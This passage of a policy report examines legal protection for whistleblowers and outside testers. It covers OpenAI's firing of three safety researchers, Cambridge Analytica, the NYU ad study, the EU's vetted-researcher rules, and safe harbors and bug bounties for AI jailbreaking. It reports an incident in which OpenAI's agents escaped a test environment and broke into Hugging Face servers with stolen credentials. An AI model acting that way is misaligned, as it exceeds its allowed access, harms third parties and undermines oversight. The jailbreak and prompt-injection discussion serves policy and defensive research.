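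The last column matters most to AI researchers, many of whom work daily with people outside their own company.

### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026 shows how much can depend on who receives a disclosure. The dispute began with an accident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI revealed the accident in July and brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

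Korbak says he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He says he replied that talking to METR was part of his job, and that he got no further details. The three wrote in an open letter that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed "sensitive details" from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

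According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied punishing them for speaking out and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". It didn't specify what they had shared or which policy they had broken, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right.

Under the test in *Street*, a lawyer for the company could have asked whether the three mainly wanted to protect the public or to settle scores with management. None of the current laws makes protection depend on the answer. Someone still has to examine the employer's motive, to decide why the company fired them. The Derbyshire centre also cited a breach of trust when it dismissed Mrs Street, and that phrase is broad enough to cover both a leaker and an inconvenient colleague.

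Whistleblower statutes protect disclosures of a danger or a breach of law, so the researchers would first need to show that they had made one. Routine technical discussion with an evaluator may not count, however useful it is for safety. Korbak could start a claim if he told METR something that pointed to a breach of OpenAI's legal duties, but probably not if he only explained how a monitoring tool worked.

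The next obstacle would be that METR isn't on SB 53's list of recipients, since it is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. The federal bill has a similar gap. A researcher who sent the same facts to California's attorney general would have a much stronger claim to protection, though the attorney general's staff would understand less of them.

Britain's law is more flexible because it treats a report to an outsider as a report to the employer if the employer's procedure authorized it. OpenAI had invited METR in, so in a British tribunal Korbak could argue that the company's procedure authorized him to talk to METR. OpenAI would answer that he had not kept to that procedure. If he lost that argument, he would have to meet the stricter conditions for reporting to an outsider, which include having a good reason for not relying on the employer. He could make the same argument under the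 EU Directive, which lets a company use an outside body to run its internal reporting channel, but an investigator of one incident may not count as such a channel.

The last question would be what caused the dismissal. OpenAI's best argument would be that it objected to how the employee handled information, not to any warning they gave. A British tribunal would ask whether a protected disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal. SB 53 sets a lower bar for the employee, who has to show only that the disclosure contributed. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. In either place, the emails, the written policy and how OpenAI treated other staff who shared similar material would be stronger evidence than anyone's account of their intentions.

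The open letter can't have caused the firings, because the three published it on October 8, a week after the first reports of their dismissal. They addressed it to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers, and according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they warned that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". If that's true, a court victory for the three would come too late to prevent much of the damage. The British commission of 2013 made a similar complaint about Britain's law, which offers a remedy only after an employer has harmed someone.

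A company could avoid most of this uncertainty by stating in writing what its staff may tell an evaluator. The company would then be enforcing a rule that both sides had read, and an employee who followed the rule could prove it.

### Frivolous claims

Dropping the motive test leaves the problem of people who send in rubbish. The problem is acute for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, because it pays for information. When a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the tipster can receive between 10% and 30% of the money. The SEC relies on people wanting that kind of gain, while Portugal's protection for hackers excludes those who seek it.

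Under rules it adopted in 2020, the SEC can permanently bar anyone who files three frivolous award applications, such as claims to a share of penalties in cases unrelated to the person's tip. Its staff must first tell the applicant that a claim looks frivolous and offer a chance to withdraw it, so an honest person who misunderstood the rules gets a warning. Because the bar depends on the number of frivolous claims, the SEC doesn't need to find out whether the applicant is greedy, deluded or malicious.

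The rule is better at limiting claims for money than at limiting the number of tips. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received nearly 25,000 whistleblower tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Such tips take up staff time even if the sender is never paid. An AI developer that invites reports of jailbreaks could face the same problem, particularly now that a model can write a plausible report in seconds. Limiting how many unsupported reports one person may file would help, as would requiring enough detail to reproduce the flaw.

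False tips about wrongdoing can also hurt the person they accuse, as Hampton's case suggests, and a cap on the number of tips wouldn't stop a single malicious letter. Penalties for knowingly false reports, like the EU's, are more useful here than a test of good faith because they punish liars without affecting people who are angry but right.

### Why outside testers get so little from these laws

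A volunteer who jailbreaks a chatbot from a paid account has no employer to be protected from. Britain's law covers "workers", including some contractors whom SB 53 leaves out. The EU Directive is the broadest of the three, but it covers only people who learned the information through work. It could cover a freelance red teamer hired by the developer, and might cover someone who finds a flaw at work in a chatbot their employer uses, but it almost certainly wouldn't cover a student who finds the same flaw at home.

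The contractor who tipped off the researcher is only slightly better protected. In California, SB 53 would not cover them, both because they are not an employee and because they told an outsider. To be protected in the EU, they would normally have to go to a public authority before the information went public, unless there was an urgent danger or a real risk that the authority would do nothing or that someone would retaliate.

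Some people want to widen the British law. *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain*, a review the government published in July 2025, still describes whistleblowing as something workers do. But its *Appendices A to K* list suggestions to extend protection to people with no tie to the organization, or to take whistleblowing out of employment law.

Even a wider law would protect reporting a danger more readily than probing for one. An insider usually has the information already, as part of the job, so a tribunal can judge whether it supported a reasonable belief without considering motive. An outsider has to do something to the system to get the information, and may do harm in the process. Even for insiders, the EU Directive excludes liability for obtaining information only if the way they obtained it was not a crime in itself. A stranger who hacks into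 files to prove a danger has no such protection, and an employee who hacks into a colleague's files can lose it even if the danger is real.

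## Platform research: Cambridge Analytica, NYU's ad study and the EU's vetted researchers

Outside researchers who study social media also depend on the company they are studying. The platform holds the data they need, such as which posts it promotes and who pays for its political ads, and it can close their accounts. Facebook made the two best-known decisions about such researchers. In 2013 it gave access to a Cambridge psychologist whose app later supplied user data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and in 2021 it cut off a New York University team studying political ads. In the EU, regulators now decide who may see a large platform's private data, and in August 2026 ChatGPT joined the list of services the rules cover.

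### How a lab's app became a commercial one

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge, studied kindness and well-being. In 2013 he was working with Facebook staff to study how people around the world express emotion, using country-level totals from the company. He also built an app to collect data on individual users, and named it after his lab. It was described on Facebook as part of a research program in the university's psychology department, according to Varsity's *Cambridge calls on Facebook to hand over information about academic’s role*.

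The description seems to have been true at that point. People who took a survey logged in through Facebook, which gave the app data from their profiles and their friends' profiles. The friends had not installed the app, and only their own privacy settings limited what it could take from them.

Early in 2014 SCL Elections, a British company, approached Kogan for personality scores of American voters. It was acting on behalf of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy with the same chief executive, Alexander Nix. That April Facebook announced that new apps could no longer collect friends' data, but it gave existing apps another year. According to a 2019 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), *In the Matter of Aleksandr Kogan and Alexander Nix*, Kogan was an appealing partner because he already had an app.

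Kogan set up a company, Global Science Research, which signed a contract with SCL in June 2014 and took over the lab's app. SCL and Cambridge Analytica paid all the costs, more than $500,000, and survey takers got a few dollars each. About half at first refused to share their Facebook data. The app then told them it would not download their name "or any other identifiable information", but it collected each person's Facebook user ID, which leads to their profile. Kogan and Nix later agreed to settle the FTC's charge that they had deceived people.

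Kogan (2018), in *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan*, told a US Senate subcommittee that none of the data from the lab's version of the app went to SCL. He said his company renamed the app and removed the references to Cambridge and academic use from its terms before collecting data for SCL. If so, the research label may have misled few of the people who took the 2014 survey. But it still helped Kogan, because an app he had registered for research kept access that a new commercial app would have lacked.

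### How many people it affected

In a letter to US attorneys general, Facebook (2018) reported that about 300,000 people worldwide had installed the app. It estimated that Kogan might have improperly shared the data of up to 87 million people, about 70 million of them in the United States. The total is an upper limit because it includes every friend whose data the app could have reached.

The FTC counted 250,000 to 270,000 app users in the United States and 50 to 65 million of their friends, including at least 30 million identifiable Americans. Kogan himself put the number of personality profiles he passed to SCL at about 30 million. By the FTC's count, each person who agreed to share their data exposed, on average, roughly 200 others who hadn't been asked.

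Kogan also told the senators that the profiles had almost no chance of helping a political campaign. He may be right, but the app still took the data without most people's knowledge.

### The checks that failed

In 2013, Facebook didn't review apps before they launched. Its policy forbade developers to sell or license user data, but it largely relied on them to obey. Kogan's new terms gave his company the right to "sell, licence" what it collected, a conflict anyone comparing the two documents would have seen. Facebook's technology chief later told British MPs that the company "did not read all the terms and conditions", according to NDTV's *Facebook Didn't Read the Terms and Conditions for the App*.

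Facebook says Kogan never told it that the app's purpose had changed. In Bloomberg's *Facebook App Developer Kogan Defends His Actions With User Data*, he replies that he made the change from research to commercial use through Facebook's developer platform. Both accounts could be true if he updated the terms and nobody at Facebook looked at them.

The university didn't catch the change either. Kogan says its ethics committees approved all his academic work, but his company held the contract with SCL. When someone asked Cambridge to investigate in 2015, it replied that the data gathering was "not undertaken at the University of Cambridge", according to Times Higher Education's *Cambridge response to Facebook data scandal ‘inadequate’*. Kogan's university post gave the app credibility, but Cambridge took no responsibility for work he did outside that post.

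In April 2014, Facebook introduced a review process that required developers who wanted more than basic data to justify what they were collecting and explain how they would use it. Facebook rejected Kogan's application. This suggests that he would have had trouble if asked why his app needed so much data, though it doesn't show that the reviewers had spotted a scheme, because Facebook rejected more than half of the apps that developers submitted over the next four years. But the review didn't apply to his existing access until May 2015, and he delivered the last of the data to SCL that month.

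After *The Guardian* reported on the arrangement in December 2015, Facebook banned the app within a week and demanded that everyone involved delete the data. Kogan, SCL and Cambridge Analytica certified in writing that they had done so. In March 2018 Facebook learned from journalists that this might be untrue, and the FTC's complaint alleged that people or organizations still had the data or models based on it. Facebook had no way to check for private copies, and Portugal's deletion rule for hackers has the same weakness.

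Kogan is therefore an awkward example of a false acceptance. There is no evidence that he was lying about his research in 2013, so he might well have passed a more careful interview then. Facebook's mistake was to judge him once, or barely at all, and leave his access open after he found a paying client.

### Facebook shuts out the NYU team

The Ad Observatory, a project at New York University (NYU), studied how Facebook targeted political ads. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that collected the ads Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one, and sent this data to the researchers. On August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts, apps and pages of the project and the people who ran it.

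Clark (2021), a Facebook product director, set out the company's case in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*. The extension collected usernames, links to profiles and other data, some of it not public and some of it about people who had neither installed the extension nor agreed to take part. Clark added that the team had designed the extension to evade detection and had once put the collected data in a public archive. Facebook had also offered the researchers another data set on the 2020 election, which they turned down.

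The researchers answered that they had taken care not to collect users' names, user IDs or friend lists, and that their volunteers had joined willingly, according to CJR's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules*. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* argues that the people who hadn't consented were advertisers, whose ads were already public. The two sides weren't necessarily contradicting each other, because Facebook meant usernames in general and the researchers may have meant the names of ordinary users. An independent expert could have settled much of the argument by reading the extension's code and checking which fields it sent.

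The alternative data set could not have shown whether Facebook's records of its own ads were complete, because checking that requires evidence that doesn't come from Facebook. It may still have been more comprehensive than what the team had collected, as Clark said.

The timing also looked bad. Laura Edelson, who ran the study with Damon McCoy, had told Facebook hours earlier that they were looking at disinformation about the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. This account comes from *Facebook Should Lift Restrictions on Public-Interest Journalism and Research* (2020), by the Knight Institute, which represents both researchers. Facebook had already objected to the study, though. It warned the team in the summer of 2020 and sent a formal letter that October with a deadline of November 30. But it left the accounts open for another eight months after the deadline, so the earlier warnings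 don't explain why it acted in August.

### The FTC's answer

Clark wrote that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order", a settlement that bound the company to protect users' data. Many readers would have thought the order left Facebook no choice. Two days after the shutdown, Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote publicly to Mark Zuckerberg to correct that impression. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* (2021), he stated that the order allowed the company to make exceptions for good-faith research that serves the public. He hoped the company wasn't using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims".

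In his letter, Levine rejected only the idea that the law had forced Facebook to refuse Edelson and McCoy. He didn't decide whether they had met any particular test of good faith, and he wrote that it wasn't the FTC's job to settle individual disputes between Facebook and others.

A Facebook spokesman defended the ban by pointing to Kogan. He said research was no excuse for scraping user data (collecting it automatically), "no matter the intent", and that Facebook had paid a $5 billion fine because a developer had done so in the name of research. But Facebook had told the attorneys general in its 2018 letter that Kogan took only what users' privacy settings allowed, through the company's own interface, and that nobody had breached its systems. A strict ban on unauthorized scraping would have stopped the NYU team but not Kogan. His case was harmful because he passed the data to a paying client,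 which nobody has accused the NYU researchers of doing.

### The Knight Institute's safe harbor

In August 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, had proposed a way to tell such cases apart. On behalf of five journalists and researchers, it asked Facebook to add a safe harbor to its terms of service. The safe harbor would have let people who qualified create temporary fake accounts and collect data automatically, both of which the terms forbid.

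In return, the project would have to aim to inform the public about a matter of public concern. The researcher would have to store data securely, use it only for that purpose and not sell or license it. They also couldn't publish anything that identified a user without the user's consent, unless the public interest clearly outweighed the user's privacy. These conditions include a test of motive, but most concern conduct, and none requires a university post or a press card.

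CJR's *Should journalists and researchers get a special exemption from Facebook’s rules?* (2018) raised the objection that fake accounts and automated collection were the same methods that had embarrassed Facebook in the Cambridge Analytica affair and in the campaign by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm. From inside the company, someone running a thousand fake accounts to study political ads looks much the same as someone running them to spread propaganda.

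The ban on selling data is the condition that would have caught Kogan, but only once someone learned of his contract, by which time he might have handed over the data. A stronger version would have required researchers to tell Facebook about the project and its funding before they started. That would have had a drawback too, since a company that knows it's being watched can change its behavior or close the accounts. More than 200 researchers backed the proposal in 2019. Facebook discussed it with the institute and turned it down.

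### Article 40, step by step

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) takes this decision away from the platform for one kind of access. Its strictest rules cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under Article 40, vetted researchers can get non-public data from these services. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act, sets out the detailed procedure. It took effect on October 29, 2025.

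Applicants register on an official website and apply for a specific project. They can apply directly to the regulator in the country where the platform is established, or to the regulator in their institution's country, which makes a first assessment. The platform's home regulator makes the final decision in either case. For most large platforms, that is Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator.

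Every researcher on the project must belong to a research organization and prove it with an employment contract or proof of another legal tie. Research organizations can be universities or other bodies whose main purpose is research, as long as they are nonprofit, put their profits back into research or have a public-interest mission that the state recognizes. The researchers don't have to be in the EU.

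They must also declare that they are independent of commercial interests relevant to the project, and disclose who is funding it, how much and for how long, including any grants they have applied for but not yet received. The funding details give a regulator names and sums to check the declaration against, so it doesn't have to rely on the researchers' word alone.

The research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU or judge what platforms are doing about them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children. Applicants must explain why they need the data they request and for how long. If they could get it elsewhere, they must justify asking the platform, for instance by showing that the other source is unreliable.

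The security condition takes more work to meet. Applicants identify what could go wrong with the data and describe how they will prevent it, perhaps with a letter from their institution committing the necessary resources. If they want personal data, they must name a legal basis for using it and show that they have assessed the privacy risks. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge and, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, within a reasonable period after finishing the research.

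These conditions require researchers to have a certain status and to provide a plan that a regulator can compare with what they later do. None of them depends on whether the researcher means well.

### Who decides, and how long it takes

The regulator has 80 working days (about 16 weeks) to approve or refuse an application, and can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets when access starts and ends and how the platform must provide it. Less sensitive data might go straight to the researchers. For more sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure environment, where researchers can analyze the data but can't take a copy away, and the system logs what each of them does.

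The platform can object if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. Its commercial interests may justify stricter handling but not an automatic refusal. If the regulator rejects the objection, the platform can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator doesn't have to take part and isn't bound by a failed mediation. This gives platforms much less power than the "final and sole discretion" over good faith that Meta and Anthropic reserved in 2024.

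The procedure is slow even when everyone meets the deadlines. A platform has five working days to ask for mediation, the parties have 20 to start it, and it can last 40. Together with the first 80, that makes 145 working days, or nearly seven months, not counting the time the regulator needs to rule on the objection.

*Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, notes that the regulator keeps monitoring researchers after approving them and can end their access if they no longer meet the conditions. Facebook had no comparable process for apps like Kogan's in 2014.

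### Forty-nine applications and no approvals

By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for social media data, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. Matheson mentions a report that the Irish regulator had rejected one application.

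On September 16, Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS told a conference in Hamburg that regulators had not yet approved any applications for private data (Bruns 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*). By then the basic 80 working days had passed for every application in the May count, so regulators must have extended their deadlines, refused applications or sent them back as incomplete. Weller said applicants faced several rounds of questions before regulators would consider approval.

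Some delay is understandable in a new system, because the first approvals will set a pattern, platforms may challenge them in court, and a leak of private data would do lasting damage to the idea of vetted access. But the system has not accepted anyone yet, so its lack of false acceptances is not evidence that it can distinguish honest researchers from impostors.

### Public data is a separate route

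Article 40 also gives researchers access to public posts and other public data in a form they can analyze in bulk. They apply to the platform rather than to a regulator. They must meet the conditions on independence, funding, security and necessity, but they don't have to belong to a research organization, so someone at a campaign group can qualify.

This route is open to more people, but the platform again decides who gets access. Weller said that application procedures vary widely, that some platforms are slow to answer, and that platforms and researchers disagree about what counts as public.

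The Commission supervises them, and it has enforced this part of Article 40 more than any other. It has opened several proceedings and accepted binding commitments from AliExpress, the Chinese shopping site. In December 2025 it issued its first decision that a company had broken the DSA, fining X (formerly Twitter) in part for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. Such fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for correcting its violations (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026).

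A researcher whom X wrongly turned away in 2023 would have waited more than two years for that decision. But unlike the NYU team, they had a legal right to access, and an authority could punish X for refusing.

### Would the EU's conditions have stopped Kogan?

The table applies each condition to Kogan's 2014 project and to someone who tests chatbots at home without an employer or institution behind them.

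| Condition | Kogan in 2014 | An unaffiliated AI tester |
|---|---|---|
| Research organization | Passes through his university post, but his company alone would fail | Fails |
| No relevant commercial interests | Fails if he is truthful | Usually passes, though paid work for a rival AI company could be a problem |
| Disclosed funding | Fails if he names SCL | Passes easily if there is no funding |
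| Necessity | Hard to justify data on tens of millions of friends | Depends on the question |
| Data security | Could pass on paper with the university's help | Hard to meet without an institution's systems |
| Free publication | Passes if he promises to publish papers | Passes |

The affiliation condition performs worst. It lets Kogan in and shuts out the home tester before anyone has looked at what either wants to do. Britain's plan to protect only accredited hackers has the same fault. Affiliation can still be useful because it provides an institution to hold responsible, but Cambridge took no responsibility for Kogan's contract.

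The funding condition works better. Kogan could have left SCL out of his application, but a signed contract and more than $500,000 in payments would have left records with both parties. A regulator probably would not have audited him at the start, but once a journalist or former colleague raised the alarm, it could have compared those records with his application without guessing at his motives.

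If he had applied in 2013, before he met SCL, he could have filled in every line truthfully. The DSA approves projects rather than people, so he would have needed a new application to use the app for a client. If he had skipped that application, a secure environment would have been the best protection, because he couldn't have copied millions of profiles out of it without a serious security failure. He might still have taken the personality scores out, since they look like research results, unless someone checked what left the system.

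The EU's conditions for vetted researchers would probably not have protected the NYU study. Edelson and McCoy were affiliated with a university and wanted to publish, but they studied American political ads, which aren't a risk to the EU. A similar study of European elections could qualify.

### What this means for AI testers

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it can search the web and the DSA has no category for AI models. OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to meet the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Academics should then be able to request non-public data about it. The delegated act's examples of such data include records of how a service moderates content and results of pre-launch tests on new features. A researcher might ask how often a ChatGPT safeguard blocked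 harmless questions during a trial, though no regulator has yet ruled on such a request.

Article 40 gives researchers access to data but not permission to attack systems. It doesn't protect a vetted researcher who jailbreaks ChatGPT if OpenAI closes their account. They would have to rely on the company's own promises, such as the researcher programs that some AI companies run. Article 40 would also be little help to someone comparing how several chatbots fail, because researchers must apply separately for each service and most AI models aren't on the list of services it covers.

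The timetable suits long studies much better than urgent ones. A developer can block a jailbreak within hours, so a tester who waits 16 weeks for permission may find that the flaw is gone or that criminals have been using it all along. Regulators could shorten the wait for people they have already approved, as long as they still checked each new project's funding and purpose.

Unaffiliated testers might qualify through the affiliation rule, which accepts "any other form of legal association" with a research organization as well as employment. A university or nonprofit lab could take on an independent tester as a visiting researcher and provide the secure computers they lack. To avoid repeating Cambridge's position, the host institution should state in writing that it is responsible for the project, including any work the tester does on it through their own company.

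## Safe harbors for outside AI testers

Outside testers who want to attack a chatbot, rather than request data about it, still depend on the company that runs it. In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues, who had tested AI systems themselves, reported that companies offered such testers little protection. Leading developers' usage policies banned jailbreaks and requests for hate speech or misinformation. Testers have to try these things to learn whether a model's safeguards work. A company that noticed could close the tester's account without giving a reason, or sue.

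Researchers often need the account they test with for their other work, so many were cautious about risking a ban. They waited to see what earlier testers had got away with, and some chose milder attacks, for instance on text rather than images. Most of the testing was on models from Meta and OpenAI. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 2 and attack it on their own computer, where nobody could suspend them, and OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its rules. What people tested therefore depended partly on the risk of a ban, which has little to do with how dangerous a model's flaws are.

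Some companies ran programs that gave researchers extra access, but the companies chose the participants. Applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. One research team emailed OpenAI to ask whether its usage policy made exceptions for research, and nobody replied.

### Seven developers in early 2024

The team compared the policies of seven developers and added what it knew about suspensions.

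| Company | Had it suspended researchers? | Did it explain enforcement? | Could users appeal? | What testing of model behavior did it allow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Some academic safety research |
| Google | None known | In part | No | None |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No | None |
| Inflection | Yes | In part | Yes | None |
| Meta | None known | No | No | Attempts to extract Llama 2's training data, and similar privacy or security tests |
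| Midjourney | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Cohere | None known | No | No | Adversarial testing, if the tester reported harmful outputs immediately |

The second column can't show which companies were tolerant, because the team knew only what colleagues had told it and withheld most details to protect those colleagues. An appeals process also proves little unless the company sometimes reverses its decisions, and the study has no figures on how often that happens.

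Midjourney suspended researchers most often. A researcher checking whether its image generator copied film stills lost a paid subscription with each ban. The company also blocked the credit cards and email addresses of people it had banned. In its terms, Midjourney warned users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You". Researchers who downloaded a model still faced some risk, since Meta's license for Llama 2 ended if someone used the model's output in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

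OpenAI's entry in the last column was new. It had widened its safe harbor in January 2024, after reading a draft of the study.

### A legal promise and a technical one

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments that would both cover research into any flaw, including every kind of output the usage policy forbids.

The first is a legal safe harbor. The company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers under hacking or copyright law, and would waive any terms of service that prevented their research. If someone else sued them, the company would state that they had acted in good faith. In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly, and keep the details private for an agreed period. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

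The team's most important condition was that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. An incident from February 2024 suggests why. OpenAI asked a court to dismiss copyright infringement claims brought by the *New York Times*, alleging that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to get its evidence. OpenAI was the defendant and had not sued a tester, but a company in that position has an interest in calling the other side's research an attack.

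A company that promises not to sue a researcher can still close the researcher's account. Under the second commitment, a technical safe harbor, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would reinstate any researcher it had wrongly suspended. It would also promise not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt the company.

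### Who would judge, and on what evidence

Under one version of the technical safe harbor, universities, nonprofits or public bodies would approve researchers before they started. Each institution would get its own API keys, decide which of its people could use them, and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan had played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data. A company could defeat the purpose by choosing only friendly partners, so the team wanted the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing with researchers, to help choose the partners.

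Companies that wouldn't give up control over access could instead offer an independent appeal after a suspension. To make appeals easier to judge, the team suggested that researchers file a plan in advance. It would name the investigators, their institution, the API key, the dates and the forbidden topics they meant to test. When the company's filters flagged an account, staff would look for a matching plan. They could suspend an account that had none. For an account with a plan, they would ask three questions:

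- Does the account belong to a recognized research institution?
- Do the violations fit the topics and dates in the plan?
- Is there evidence that the researcher broke the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw without warning?

The company could still suspend a researcher who passed, but it would have to explain why to their supervisor or institution. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer, with a decision in perhaps 30 days.

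The most useful question is whether a tester's requests match the plan they filed beforehand. A plan to test whether a chatbot gives advice on self-harm wouldn't explain 300 requests for ransomware, and a reviewer can compare the two without guessing at anyone's motives. The plan also shows what the tester intended before they had any reason to invent an excuse. But an attacker could file a plan broad enough to cover almost everything, so the reviewer would have to reject vague ones.

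The first question has the same fault as the EU's rules for vetted researchers, because it excludes people who test at home, however carefully they work. The team wanted the list of institutions to include research groups with a good record, such as EleutherAI, as well as universities. That would help testers who could join such a group. But someone who finds a jailbreak by accident would have neither a plan nor an institution, and would have to depend on the company's goodwill.

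### Would attackers claim the exemption?

Under the proposals in the 2024 study and Stanford HAI's later brief, claiming to be a researcher would not be enough to gain protection. Researchers would have to show afterwards that they had kept to the law and the disclosure policy, which an attacker who had sold a flaw or used it on someone couldn't do. Both present this requirement as a reply to the objection that every attacker a company catches will claim to be a researcher. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre stressed that the protection would apply only to people who followed strict rules that others could verify.

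This answer works well for the legal promise. The company loses nothing by waiting, because it can still sue an impostor once it knows the facts, and a company's litigation policy influences few criminals.

The case for the technical promise is much weaker. If a company leaves an account open while someone works out whether its owner is honest, the owner can go on collecting dangerous answers, and the company can't take them back if it later finds bad faith. Registration reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since attackers have stolen API keys from legitimate customers before. A company could reasonably keep its filters on for the most dangerous topics, such as biological weapons, and promise a quick appeal for the rest. The study conceded that the trade-off with misuse needed more evidence.

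The number of bans also makes it hard to find researchers' appeals. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Those bans were for violations of all kinds, and nobody has published how many affected researchers. If the share was one in 10,000, a figure invented for illustration, 145 researchers lost their accounts in six months. An independent panel could easily hear 145 appeals, but it would first have to find them among all the others, which would be much easier if researchers had filed their plans in advance.

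### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allow in 2026

In 2023 many leading AI developers promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. The clearest progress since then has been in reward programs, which pay for some of the testing that usage policies used to forbid outright. Each company still chooses the topics.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It pays for reports of hidden text that can hijack an AI agent at least half the time, other harmful actions by agents, and ways around OpenAI's own account bans. Banned researchers who open new accounts are doing something similar to that last category, so the same act could earn a reward or another ban depending on whether the person reports it.

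OpenAI's public program still excludes jailbreaks. The company occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risks, but researchers have to apply to join. Its policy on publicly cataloguing security flaws also excludes jailbreaks, which it asks people to report through separate channels. OpenAI also has a network of outside red teamers, but it commissions their work, and CyberScoop reports that some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

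Anthropic pays for jailbreaks under narrow conditions through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Accepted participants get free access to a version of Anthropic's latest model and try to make it answer a set of harmful biology questions. They can earn up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that works across many requests. Because Anthropic authorizes these attacks, the program gives participants much of what a technical safe harbor would.

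In exchange, testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the program exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to publish a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. For ordinary security flaws, by contrast, Anthropic's policy is to support researchers' right to publish and ask only to coordinate the timing.

Keeping a method of extracting weapons information secret makes some sense, because a fix may not block every variant. But under this agreement the public may never learn how often the safeguards failed or how long a fix took, which is information that independent testing is meant to provide.

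Anthropic's usage policy makes an exception for security work on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. This covers a consultant who uses Claude to examine a client's network, but not someone who attacks Claude itself without permission from Anthropic, which owns it.

Google still treats security and content separately. Its reward program for AI flaws covers three of four categories of prompt attack, and reports of forbidden content go elsewhere.

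Smaller companies have often written nothing. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI vendors handle flaw reports, found that most vendors, 115 in all, had not updated their disclosure policies to cover AI flaws. One was Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. It has fixed AI flaws, including one that let hidden instructions run code on a user's machine, but a researcher reading its policy beforehand couldn't have known whether a report would be welcome.

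### HackerOne's standard terms

Standard terms would save each company from writing its own and each researcher from reading dozens of versions. HackerOne published such terms for AI on January 20, 2026. Its definition of good-faith AI research resembles the Justice Department's definition of good-faith security research, with two changes that help testers.

HackerOne requires testing to be for "the purposes of" finding or fixing a problem but leaves out the word "solely", so a researcher who also hopes for a fee or a published paper is better protected. The problem can be an "unintended outcome" as well as a security flaw, which would cover a chatbot that turns down job applicants with foreign names.

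Another clause may cause trouble in that case, because it requires the findings to mainly help the AI system or "those who use such AI system". The employer used the system, and the rejected applicants may never have done so. A researcher could reply that removing the bias makes the system itself safer, but clearer wording would mention the people a system affects.

The promises apply to research that the tester has "reported to us while this program is active". Someone who tries 500 jailbreaks and finds that none works has no flaw to report, so it would be safer to send a short note about the failed tests.

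HackerOne's guidance to its customers adds two rules. A company shouldn't decide alone that something was not good-faith research, and it can't withdraw protection retroactively because of a later disagreement. These rules address the complaint about "sole discretion" that Longpre and colleagues made in 2024, but both have gaps. If the company and the researcher disagree, HackerOne tells them to look to best practices but names nobody to settle the dispute. The ban on retroactive withdrawal doesn't apply where there is clear evidence of bad faith, because HackerOne reasons that such research never qualified for protection. A company that wants to abandon a researcher can therefore claim to have found such evidence.

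The statement that companies adopt also omits both rules. A researcher in court could quote the guidance to show what the statement was supposed to mean, but a judge might give the guidance less weight than the company's own words.

The statement doesn't mention account suspensions. It exempts good-faith research from terms of service that would interfere with it, so a company that banned a tester for violating those terms would break its commitment. But an automated filter doesn't account for the exemption, and the statement includes no appeal process or deadline for restoring an account.

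### Who has adopted the terms

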